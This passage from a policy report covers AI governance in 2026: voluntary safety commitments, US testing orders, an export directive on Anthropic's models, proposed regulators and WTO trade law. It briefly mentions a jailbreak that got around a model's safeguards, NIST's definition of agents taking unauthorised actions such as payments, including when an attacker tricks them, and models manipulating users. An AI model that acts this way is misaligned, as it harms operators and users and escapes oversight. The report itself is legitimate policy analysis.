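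Governments also differ in which texts they support. In September 2026, leaders of more than 20 countries asked for safety tests before release, independent evaluation and common international norms. Germany and Spain signed that declaration but are on neither Paris list. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that France, Britain and Japan were not among the declaration's first signatories. Canada, Finland and the Netherlands backed both texts.

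### Objections and the "first step" reply

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the Paris Call lacks enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content, but said that without regulators to follow up, it "will never work" because it "hasn't worked before".

He gave the example of Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia where a mass shooting took place in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier but had not told the police. The Paris Call mentions sharing "precursor signals of serious harm", which might cover such a case, but a company would still decide for itself whether to report one.

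Supporters reply that voluntary texts are a first step. Discussing a separate charter on children and AI, President Macron said that France and its partners were creating the beginnings of frontier AI regulation, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). He added that France would push for European rules and for other countries to follow. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announces that Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its G20 presidency in 2027, and that its testing institute will publish proposed international standards for discussion.

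The process that began in Hiroshima has been less encouraging. *¡El G7 no debe acelerar sino asegurar la IA!*, a TV BUS opinion piece from before the G7's 2026 summit, argues that it quickly lost momentum. In 2025 the G7 leaders wrote about trust as a way to reassure customers, and in 2026 their digital ministers welcomed a few more participating companies while calling for faster AI adoption. Three years after Hiroshima, the G7 had taken no further steps towards binding rules.

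A slow start would matter less if companies kept their promises in the meantime and governments later turned them into law.

### How well companies kept earlier promises

The Seoul commitments are the easiest to check, because they had a deadline and required a public document. By late 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. By that count, eight of the twenty signatories had not, including Mistral AI, which later signed the Paris Call. xAI published a draft in time for the February summit but took another six months to finish it.

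Stelling and colleagues, who work with the non-profit SaferAI, then scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices in the twelve would have reached 52%. Most frameworks set no numerical limit on the risk the company would tolerate and no point at which it would pause development.

A low score does not prove a breach, since many criteria go beyond what the companies promised in Seoul. The missing pause points are more serious, because a promise to stop above a threshold means little if the framework does not clearly define that threshold. SaferAI is not a neutral judge, since it campaigns for stricter risk management and later signed the Paris Call, but the frameworks are public, so anyone can repeat the assessment.

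An earlier set of promises gives similar results. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on promises they made to the American government in 2023. The average was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting models from theft was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The study counted only what companies had disclosed, so the scores reflect what outsiders can check more than what companies do. A company with excellent security that it never described would also score zero on protecting models from theft.

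Nobody has the authority to settle disputes over alleged breaches. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety document for it about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google maintained that it was honouring them. The commitments set no deadline for publishing after a release, so each side could defend its reading.

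The OECD reports are informative but hard to compare. In *How Are AI Developers Managing Risks?* (2025), the OECD found that the first twenty organisations to report assessed risks very differently, and that tools for tracing AI-generated content were mostly limited to the largest companies. All of them answered the same questions, but largely in their own words. One company might describe testing for cyberattacks in a paragraph about its values and another in a list of methods, but neither description would show whether the model had passed. The standardised format for results promised in Paris would help if it included figures and the settings used to produce them.

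### From company practice to law

The reply that voluntary commitments are a "first step" is better supported by the record on legislation. The Seoul commitments spread safety frameworks to companies that had none, the European code made a framework part of a developer's route to compliance, and California's SB 53 legally required large developers to publish theirs. Incident reporting went from a general aim in the Hiroshima code to fixed deadlines in Europe, California and New York.

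Voluntary texts probably influenced the content of these rules more than the decision to adopt them. EU negotiators had reached a political agreement on the AI Act by December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit. The Seoul commitments then gave the drafters of the European code a model that companies had already accepted. This made the code easier to agree on, and signatories had less room to call it unworkable.

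Basing laws on voluntary commitments favours rules that companies find tolerable. Publishing a framework is easy for a large developer, and the practice spread quickly. Outside evaluation is more intrusive, and neither American state made it compulsory. If legislators mainly copy existing practice, the level of protection depends on how much companies choose to do before a law passes, and they can change that choice.

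### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

In its original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, regardless of what other companies did. In February 2026 the company replaced the policy with a version that no longer contained this unilateral commitment.

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It said the company that paused would also lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic added that the science of evaluation had not produced the clear danger signals the company had hoped for, and that no single company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do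 alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and introduces regular public reports on risk.

These reports may give outsiders more information than before. Anthropic can still choose to pause, but it no longer breaks a commitment if it does not. OpenAI had made a milder change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

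Anthropic's reasoning about pauses resembles the argument for a race to the bottom, in which no steelworks wants to be the only one with filters. The company's own history partly contradicts this reasoning, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks after Anthropic did, so acting first had some influence. However, a framework is easier for competitors to copy than a pause. If Anthropic is right about pauses, the remedy is a limit that also binds its competitors, which another voluntary commitment cannot provide.

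The laws that grew out of company practice differ in how far they would prevent such a change. SB 53 holds a large developer to its published framework but lets it rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The European code, which Anthropic signed, bans signatories from proceeding with an unacceptably risky model, whatever their competitors are doing.

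## United States standards set by the executive and proposed by AI companies

California can hold a large developer to its published safety framework, but Congress has passed no equivalent national law. National standards for frontier models come instead from executive agencies and from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, developers choose whether to let the government test their models. Ten days later, however, the government required Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of its two most advanced models.

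### What the June order asks of developers

Much of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* concerns the defence of computer systems against hackers who use AI. Section 3 sets up a review of new models:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified test of how well models can hack.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
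3. A developer that takes part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

NIST, the government's standards agency, has only a consulting role. Section 3 states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for AI models, so developers can decline the review without penalty. But the order gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives on federal agencies' cyber defences. The order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer that disputes the result of its review cannot sue under it.

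The standard is secret. The White House went through a draft of the detailed framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on 4 August and had no plans to publish it, Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. It finalised the text that month but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the relevant expertise can catch its mistakes.

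Some of this secrecy is sensible, because developers could train their models on published test questions. But that doesn't explain the lack of public criteria for choosing trusted partners. The choice determines which banks and power companies can use the strongest models to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. The Federation wants NIST to publish the criteria.

The order also became weaker between draft and signature. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with each model, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), notes reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, had raised concerns. The law firm Pillsbury says the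 White House reportedly edited the order in response to industry. This is better evidence of industry influence than anyone has found for most of JTC 21's drafts, because an early version contained a stricter requirement that the final one lacks. But the change may have reduced protection only slightly, since developers can refuse a voluntary review and more of them would probably have refused one that lasted three months.

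### NIST and its testing centre

NIST, part of the Commerce Department, mostly writes voluntary guidance. Its testing centre, CAISI, examines new models before release under agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The centre is now called CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because a presidential order required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

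CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says that the government hired and fired one director within days in April, that the next resigned after a few months, and that by November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff will soften or suppress the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money.

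CAISSI still helps to write guidance. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains the guidance's central term, "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. An unauthorised payment by an agent during a test would qualify. If an attacker had tricked the agent into paying, the agencies would treat the payment as instructed and would not consider the agent the primary cause.

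Companies should restrict what agents can reach, assume agents will find any gaps, and be able to shut the agents down quickly. They should also assess the risks before a training run and begin only when their leadership is satisfied. The developer decides how much risk is acceptable, as with the European code's risk tiers, but here it doesn't have to justify the decision to a regulator.

Members of NIST's industry consortium commented on the AI incident response practices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. OpenAI reports in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it belongs to that consortium and takes part in SC 42, the international committee for AI standards. A large developer can therefore comment on the American guidance and help draft the international standard on the same subject.

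### How American rules reach foreign users

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter suspending access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains.

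Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable's safeguards. The company said the method exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It also said the American government and Britain's testing institute had helped test the safeguards before launch, so cooperating beforehand had not protected it. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders could not judge who was right because the government did not publish its letter or its reasons.

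The legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often done so to stop sales of chip-making equipment to specific buyers in China. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) points out that it was new to apply the power to all foreigners everywhere and to people who merely use a model.

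The directive was formally consistent with the executive order, which rules out mandatory licensing only under its own Section 3 and, in another section, preserves agencies' powers under other laws. A developer could therefore have completed the voluntary review, released its model and still needed a licence the following week.

The freeze ended on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic accepted a set of security commitments in exchange. Anthropic could have refused them, but only by keeping its models switched off. According to the German broadcaster DW, the company must look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. The Commerce Department can bring the restrictions back if Anthropic breaks its commitments or if circumstances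 change.

OpenAI avoided an order by agreeing in advance. It released GPT-5.6 first to government-approved partners, and Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" during talks with officials, as Smillie (2026) reports in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* This was in early July, a month before the White House finished the framework for such reviews.

If the French maker of the CV-ranking tool had built it on Fable 5, the tool would have stopped working that evening. The company could have switched to an older Anthropic model, but neither it nor the French government had any say in the American decision. Unlike the Brussels effect, American control over access works even when companies could cheaply make separate versions for different markets, because the government can stop the supplier from serving foreigners at all. But this control depends on foreign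 users having no good substitute, and each interruption gives them a reason to look for one.

### Three designs from company leaders

The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all published plans for something more orderly in June and July 2026.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and a regulator, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block or reverse a model's release. Anthropic (2026) published a detailed framework alongside the essay. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the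 other three worse. An independent evaluator would then publish its own view of the company's risk report.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Amodei's agency as able to block a model from the first day, but the framework presents blocking powers as options and allows for governments to start with something lighter. Under one option, the agency could act only on listed failings, such as an unqualified evaluator, or on a finding by the developer or evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. If both rated the model safe, the agency could not stop it, even if its own scientists disagreed. The restriction is meant to prevent arbitrary decisions, a worry that the order against Fable 5 makes easy to understand. It would also make the choice of evaluator decisive. Anthropic recognises that companies may shop around for a lenient one, and suggests that the government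 could rate evaluators and assign good ones at random.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he gives it a board that includes independent experts and people from the open-source community, and most of its funding from industry. The body would decide which models count as frontier models and how to test them. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to enter the American market, whatever its country of origin. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted it running before the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

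Altman's plan is the most international. He raised it at a lunch with G7 leaders in June, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), and published it in the Financial Times on 1 July. He proposes a US-led forum of government representatives, independent experts and others that would agree on standards and analyse risks. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes him as saying the forum would also make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules".

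| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standards | A federal agency, with each developer writing its own safety framework | The new body, at first in consultation with developers | The forum |
| Who pays | Government or a pooled fund for evaluators | Mostly industry | No payer named in SiliconANGLE's account |
| What could be blocked | New models and, in extreme cases, use of released ones | Frontier models that fail the tests, but only after these become mandatory | Access to the technology for those who break the rules |
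| Who could appeal | The developer, through fast-tracked judicial review | Not specified | No appeal named in SiliconANGLE's account |

None of the three gives anyone except a developer a right of appeal. If the regulator cleared a dangerous model, a hospital or a foreign government could not use these procedures to challenge the decision. Anthropic's published evaluations would at least show them the reasoning.

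Altman's forum resembles the nuclear inspectorate he cites as a model, but SiliconANGLE notes that inspectors can visit an enrichment plant, while outsiders see little of what happens in a data centre. The forum would therefore rely on the threat of withholding models. The Commerce Department used the same method in June, but the forum would include other countries. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that governments accept the offer only if civil society joins the process and the results are binding.

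OpenAI has asked for more at home, calling in June for mandatory testing by CAISI before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. Axios reported in September that the company was also proposing standards ahead of Altman's address to the United Nations. A policy plan on OpenAI's website combines mandatory national rules, state laws until Congress acts, compatible international methods, and standards that the leading developers would write themselves, "with or without government support". The developer-written standards could produce results soonest because they need nobody else's agreement. They would also give developers a finished text to present to Congress, and first drafts have tended to survive in standards work.

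### What FINRA's record suggests

FINRA, a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, licenses brokers and writes and enforces rules for them (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). It answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve most of its rules. A broker that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. An AI standards body that faithfully copied FINRA would therefore include a right of appeal, which Hassabis's essay leaves out.

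Brokers do not simply control FINRA under this arrangement, since its public governors must outnumber those from industry. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, nevertheless reports concerns about "composition drift", in which the public governors acquire conflicts of interest and the board's priorities shift with them. Counting seats may miss this kind of capture, much as a headcount of JTC 21 does not show who does the work.

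FINRA's best-known failures, over the Madoff and Stanford frauds, were not clearly caused by industry capture either. An internal review in 2009 found that FINRA had received warnings about Stanford years earlier and had not pursued them properly, partly because staff doubted that the products fell within its remit. An AI body could make the same mistake. If it tested only for cyberattacks and biological weapons, nobody there would be responsible for catching a model that manipulated its users.

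An AI body funded by a few developers would depend more on each member than FINRA does, since FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. If six developers split a $300 million budget equally, the body would risk losing $50 million by failing one developer's model. Nguyen and colleagues consider the closest parallel to be credit rating agencies, which took fees from the firms whose bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They propose that industry money should not fund the writing of standards. Companies could instead fund shared testing tools under multi-year agreements that also guarantee access to their models.

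Nguyen and colleagues also warn that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. They offer no evidence, but it is a reasonable guess. The EU has its own rules for these models, and Britain has learned how quickly the US government can affect its access to them. Reluctant countries may still comply, as they did with the first Basel accord. Nguyen and colleagues propose reserving seats for allied governments from the start, which would give foreign users some of the influence they lacked in June.

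The objection also has a commercial side. Axios observes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would spare most small companies, and Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier. Chinese open models are more exposed. The Decoder notes that mandatory American reviews could severely restrict them or shut them out of the market, which would suit their American competitors even if the reviews were justified on safety grounds.

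### Whether only developers can do the testing

The main defence of an industry-funded body is that nobody else has the models or enough people who understand them. Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom worked as AI specialists for the NSA and NIST, agree that expertise has moved into the private sector. A centre with $10 million a year cannot match private salaries. The government already relies on companies for some of its tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISSI to measure how much a model helps a novice with knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

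The argument is weaker on access than on expertise because a law can require developers to provide access to their models. The events of June left little doubt that a company will comply with a federal order the same day.

Expertise is harder to compel, though the government has more of it than CAISI's size suggests. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and work for the agencies concerned, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. They would still need developers to teach them how the newest models behave. That is a reason to involve company engineers in designing tests, but not to let AI companies decide the results.

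Hassabis partly accepts this. He expects developers to help with the first tests and thinks the body should then build its own and keep the questions secret. His plan sets no date for that change, and a body that can hire only from the companies it tests may keep putting it off.

### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much else they would settle:

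- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

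Any of these bills would let Congress decide whether the government may block a model and which agency may do it. The president now makes those choices by order and can reverse them the same way. A statute would also last beyond one administration and could allow developers or others to go to court. The new regulator would still have to work out most of the tests and thresholds, so the bills would return less power to Congress than their titles suggest. Trahan's would return the least, since without binding standards the regulator would have to decide what counts as dangerous.

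The bills would set minimum standards, because none of them overrides stronger state laws. An earlier bipartisan draft, from June, would have temporarily suspended certain state AI laws, according to Pillsbury. In its framework, Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal rules are at least as strong as the strongest measures it proposes. OpenAI expects the states to lead. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, calls this "reverse federalism", in which laws in California, New York and Illinois become the basis for a national standard and then for a US-led global one. Rules passed by three US state legislatures would then eventually reach users in France without a vote by any French legislature.

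Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, developers would be working until mid-2028 under the June order and any letters the Commerce Department chose to send.

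## Treaties and trade agreements that constrain national AI rules

Any country's AI laws, including the bills before Congress, have to fit the trade agreements it has already signed. The most important of these agreements predate ChatGPT. Some limit how far a government may depart from international standards, and others limit what it may ask a software company to hand over.

### The duty to use international standards

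The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) has been in force since 1995 and binds every WTO member. It is meant to stop countries from using product rules to shut out foreign goods. Governments can still pursue legitimate objectives such as safety, but under Article 2.2 their mandatory rules must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve them.

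Under Article 2.4, if a relevant international standard exists or is nearly finished, governments must use it "as a basis for" their technical regulations. They can depart from it if it would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for their objective, for instance because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems. Article 5.4 gives governments a similar duty for testing and certification procedures.

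Article 2.5 of the WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade gives some legal protection to governments that follow international standards. If a regulation serves an objective such as safety and matches the standard, it is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The EU's presumption of conformity is similar but protects firms.

The agreement does not list the bodies whose standards count. In 2000 the TBT Committee, in which all WTO members sit, adopted six principles for developing international standards:

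- **Transparency:** outsiders can see what a body is working on and comment in time.
- **Openness:** the relevant bodies of all WTO members can join on equal terms.
- **Impartiality and consensus:** the process does not favour one supplier, country or region.
- **Effectiveness and relevance:** the standard meets a real regulatory or market need.
- **Coherence:** the body avoids duplicating the work of other international bodies.
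- **Development dimension:** developing countries get help to take part.

In a 2012 dispute over "dolphin-safe" tuna labels, Mexico relied on a definition from a regional agreement. Countries could join that agreement only by invitation, so the definition did not count as an international standard. The testing guidance from the network of government AI institutes would probably not qualify either, because most countries are outside the network. Standards from SC 42 have a much better claim, because national standards bodies from any country can join it.

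### How a sardine standard became a legal test

From 1989, European law reserved the name "preserved sardines" for one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, which lives mainly in the eastern North Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. Peru exports a related fish, *Sardinops sagax*. A standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations food standards body, allowed sellers to call that fish sardines if they added a qualifier such as a country or region, as in "Peruvian sardines". Codex standards are voluntary, and Europe had not followed this one.

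Peru began a WTO complaint on 20 March 2001, according to USTR's *Trade Description of Sardines*. In addition to its claim under Article 2.4, Peru argued that the European law was discriminatory and too restrictive. Horn and Weiler (2005) point out in *European Communities-Trade Description of Sardines* that the panel decided the case entirely on Article 2.4. The panel therefore had to compare a binding European law with a text that no European legislature had adopted.

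Europe appealed. In *European Communities* (2002), the WTO Appellate Body rejected Europe's argument that the Codex standard counted only if Codex had adopted it by consensus. It also found that European law banned a name that the standard allowed, so the standard could not be the law's "basis".

Europe could still win if the standard was ineffective or inappropriate for Europe's objectives, which were consumer protection, fair competition and market transparency. The panel had put the burden of proving this on Europe. The Appellate Body moved the burden to Peru, but found that Peru had proved the standard would work. Shoppers can tell from a label reading "Peruvian sardines" that the fish is not the local kind, and the evidence did not show that most European consumers thought only *Sardina pilchardus* could be a sardine. In 2003 Europe changed its law to let sellers use the word "sardines"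 with the scientific name of the species.

European shoppers lost little, because they could still read on the label what was in the tin. The same reasoning could harm people more if an international AI standard protected them less than their own law.

### A strict AI testing rule under the same steps

Suppose country A bans the sale of CV-ranking tools unless a test shows that they shortlist women at no less than 90% of the rate for men. An ISO standard calls for bias testing but lets each seller set its own limit. Country B, whose exporters fail country A's test, complains to the WTO.

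1. **Is A's rule a technical regulation?** It is mandatory and sets a characteristic that a particular product must have, so it probably is. The testing procedure falls under the parallel duty in Article 5.4.
2. **Is there a relevant international standard?** The ISO text covers the same subject and comes from an open body, so probably yes.
3. **Did A use it as a basis?** A could copy the ISO test method and add its own limit. If the ISO text does not mention limits, A has only filled a gap. If the text expressly leaves the limit to the seller, B can argue that A has contradicted it, as Europe contradicted the Codex standard.
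4. **Would the ISO text achieve A's objective?** B has to prove that it would. This would be difficult, because a seller could follow the ISO text and set its limit at 70%.

B could still argue under Article 2.2 that A should have made sellers publish their scores and let employers choose, which would restrict trade less. A could reply that publication would not protect an applicant whose employer ignores the score.

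On these facts A would probably win. Its case would be weaker if the ISO text set a limit of 80%, because B could then argue that countries had already agreed on what counts as fair enough. A would answer that the agreement's preamble lets each country protect people at the level it considers appropriate. This is a good answer, but A would need lawyers and several years to establish it.

International AI standards currently do little to constrain governments, because most standards set processes and contain few figures that a national law could contradict. More precise standards would help people in countries without their own rules, but would also give exporters a stronger case against countries that want to go beyond the standards.

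Enforcement of WTO rules is also weak. The Appellate Body has not had enough members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can often block the result by appealing. The EU, China and some other members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves.

The agreement probably has more influence while officials are still drafting rules. Members must notify the TBT Committee of draft regulations that depart from international standards and may significantly affect trade, and other members can then object. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) reports that governments have already notified the committee of AI rules. A small country that expects objections from a large trading partner may copy the ISO text to avoid them.

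### Whether AI is a product at all

The TBT Agreement covers products, not services. An AI model inside a hospital scanner crosses the border as part of a product. If an employer in Lyon pays a monthly subscription for a ranking tool that runs on a server in Toronto, the tool looks more like a service.

고 (2026), a South Korean trade official, argues in *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제* that the drafters of the WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) had static, tangible goods in mind. AI has features of both goods and services and can change after it has passed a test, so a customs officer may learn little about the current version from a certificate issued for an earlier one.

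*Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* treats classifying software as a good or a service as a strategic choice, because it determines which WTO rules apply. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) has no equivalent of Article 2.4, and many of its duties apply only in sectors that a country has agreed to open. A government with a strict AI rule would therefore usually prefer to call the software a service.

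Classifying AI as a service would not remove every risk under trade law. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (Soprana, 2024) examines the EU's AI Act under both agreements and finds that its bans on practices such as social scoring may conflict with the EU's duties on market access and on equal treatment of similar goods and services. The EU would also find it awkward to deny that the Act regulates products, since it modelled the Act on its product safety laws.

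### Clauses that protect source code

Some newer trade agreements limit regulators' access to source code, the instructions that programmers write. Two of the best known are the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Japan, Australia and Canada, and the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA). Both bar governments from demanding this access as a condition for importing, selling or using foreign software.

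| | CPTPP, Article 14.17 (2018) | USMCA, Article 19.16 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Source code of mass-market software | Source code of software generally, and algorithms expressed in it |
| What it leaves out | Software for critical infrastructure | No similar exclusion |
| What regulators may do | Order changes to the code so that it complies with the law | Demand the code or algorithm for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, if they keep it confidential |

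Consumer groups and some trade lawyers say these clauses obstruct audits. The USMCA exception covers "specific" inquiries, so it may not cover a law that makes every seller submit its code before launch. It also mentions only regulators and courts, so it does not help a trade union or university researcher who suspects that a hiring tool penalises career gaps. The CPTPP has no express exception for inspections, so a regulator would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions.

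Software companies and the negotiators who wrote the clauses reply that source code is valuable and easy to copy, and that some governments have used product approval to obtain technology for domestic competitors. They argue that the clauses ban only blanket demands, so a regulator with a reason to investigate can still do so.

The clauses probably matter less for AI audits than either side suggests. A modern model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and it is unclear whether these count as source code or as an algorithm. Many useful tests also don't require access to source code or algorithms. New York's bias audits compare a tool's results for different groups, and the government institutes ran their joint tests by asking models questions.

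The AI Act also treats source code as a last resort. A regulator can demand it for a high-risk system only with a reasoned request and after tests and documents have proved insufficient. That power would fit fairly easily within an exception like the USMCA's. The critics have a stronger case about routine checks before launch, such as those of the aviation-style regulator that Amodei proposes. A government could call each check an "examination", but a trading partner could reply that checks applied to everyone are not specific, as the exception requires.

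Better drafting can solve much of this problem. The EU's trade agreement with New Zealand, in force since 2024, lets regulators and conformity assessment bodies see source code before or after a product goes on sale, including to check compliance with laws against bias. The United States withdrew its support for source code clauses in WTO talks in October 2023, saying it needed room to debate regulation at home. The 2024 text on electronic commerce from those talks has no such clause.

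Trade agreements that mention AI directly require much less. Da Fonseca Azevedo counted five with specific AI provisions in 2024, and most only encourage cooperation on trustworthy AI. The agreement between Britain and Singapore goes furthest, covering technical standards, algorithmic transparency and joint testing. None of the five dealt with AI's effects on human rights.

### Trade deals since 2025

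In 2025 the Trump administration used the threat of tariffs to quickly negotiate a series of trade deals. Several cover digital rules or acceptance of American standards.

| Text | Digital rules | Standards |
|---|---|---|
| US–Indonesia joint statement, July 2025 | Indonesia will give certainty about transfers of personal data to the United States | Indonesia will accept cars built to American standards and medical devices that the American regulator, the FDA, has authorised |
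| EU–US joint statement, August 2025 | Both will address "unjustified digital trade barriers" | Both intend to recognise each other's car standards |
| US–Malaysia agreement, October 2025 | Malaysia will not make American firms hand over source code as a condition of doing business | Malaysia will accept cars built to American standards |
| US–South Korea fact sheet, November 2025 | South Korea will not discriminate against American firms in its rules for online platforms | South Korea will lift its limit on imports of cars that meet American standards instead of its own |

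None of these texts calls for a country to adopt an American AI safety standard. Indonesia's one-way commitment to recognise FDA authorisation of medical devices may still affect AI, because many authorised devices contain it. An Indonesian hospital could use a diagnostic tool that only American officials had assessed.

Canada provides the clearest evidence that trade pressure can change a digital rule. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and two days later Canada announced it would drop the tax. No comparable case is on record for an AI safety rule.

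The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties is the most plausible example of American pressure changing EU AI rules. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries with digital rules that he considered discriminatory, and that November the Commission proposed the delay in its Digital Omnibus. But the Commission said throughout that its digital laws were not up for negotiation. Large European companies had also asked for a delay, and the standards were late, so the timing alone does not show that American pressure was the cause. The code of practice for general-purpose models is evidence against a general retreat, because its rules on outside evaluation became stricter while the US government was objecting to it.

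The threat has also weakened somewhat since February 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law used to impose many of the tariffs did not authorise them.

### A treaty that states must ratify

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. Unlike the commitments companies and governments made in Seoul or Paris, it legally binds the countries that ratify it. They must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks, tell people in some situations that they are dealing with AI, and give people whose rights are seriously affected by AI a way to complain.

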